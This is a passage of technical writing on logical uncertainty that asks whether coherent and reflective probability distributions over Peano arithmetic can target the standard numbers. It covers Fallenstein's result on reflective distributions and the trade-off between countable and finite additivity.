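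The strongest argument for the standard numbers comes from questions about programs. "This program halts" means that it halts after 1 step, or 2 steps, or some other standard number of steps. Suppose a program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Some consistent extensions of PA contain the sentence that it halts, but it never does. A reasoner that gives those extensions weight 1/10 is giving probability 1/10 to something the program cannot do.

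Doubt about whether the standard numbers are definite enough to serve as a target also extends to coherence. Coherence requires certainty about exactly the theorems of PA, which are the sentences that have a proof with a standard number of steps. It therefore already relies on the distinction between standard numbers and other objects.

One might reply that only finite questions matter in practice. Someone choosing a cipher, for instance, needs to know whether any attack of limited length breaks it within a limited time. PA settles every such question, so all coherent distributions agree on the answer. General claims can still make finite questions easier to answer. Nobody can count the arrangements of 100 objects one at a time, but a general formula gives their number immediately. That formula is a theorem, though, so a reasoner can use it without being certain of any unprovable claim.

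The choice of target therefore matters most to someone who needs a verdict on all cases at once. For a finite decision, a logical inductor's confidence that PA is consistent up to a specified proof length is usually enough. But if the aim is to believe what is true about arithmetic, an inductor that settles on 0.9 for Con(PA) falls short.

### Reflective distributions and standard theories

Self-knowledge makes the standard numbers harder to aim at. Benja Fallenstein proved that every coherent, reflective distribution over a consistent theory that contains PA gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. The language here contains the symbol Pr. A standard theory is a complete set of sentences that meets two conditions:

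- It contains all the truths about the standard numbers.
- Some function from sentences to ordinary real numbers between 0 and 1 makes its statements "a < Pr(φ) < b" correct for all rational a and b.

The proof uses V again. The reflective distribution gives V probability 1, so it also gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr(V) < 1. By the reflection principle, it gives probability 1 to Pr(V) > 1 − 1/n for each standard number n ≥ 1. A coherent distribution is a countably additive measure over complete theories, so the theories that contain all these statements have total weight 1. But no ordinary real number is below 1 and above 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so no standard theory contains all the statements, and the standard theories have total weight 0.

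A reflective reasoner can still be right about ordinary arithmetic, because there is a reflective distribution that gives probability 1 to every truth about the standard numbers. Its theories are nonstandard only in their statements about Pr. But if an arithmetical formula defines Pr, as in the distribution that Eisenstat helped construct, then V is a false sentence of arithmetic with probability 1, so the set of all truths about the standard numbers has probability 0. This follows from the reflection principle, no matter how hard the distribution is to compute.

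The theorem depends on countable additivity. If weights only have to add up over finitely many disjoint sets, some measure on the standard theories satisfies a version of the reflection principle. This measure gives weight 1 to each statement "Pr(V) > 1 − 1/n", but weight 0 to the claim that all of them hold, which would mean Pr(V) = 1. Cieśliński and colleagues recommend their finitely additive system as the background for studying disputed principles about self-referential probability.

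Finite additivity is a problem for anyone who wants the standard numbers as a target so that a reasoner can learn from examples. The measure gives probability 1 to every instance of a universal claim and probability 0 to the claim itself, which is the largest possible violation of the Gaifman condition.
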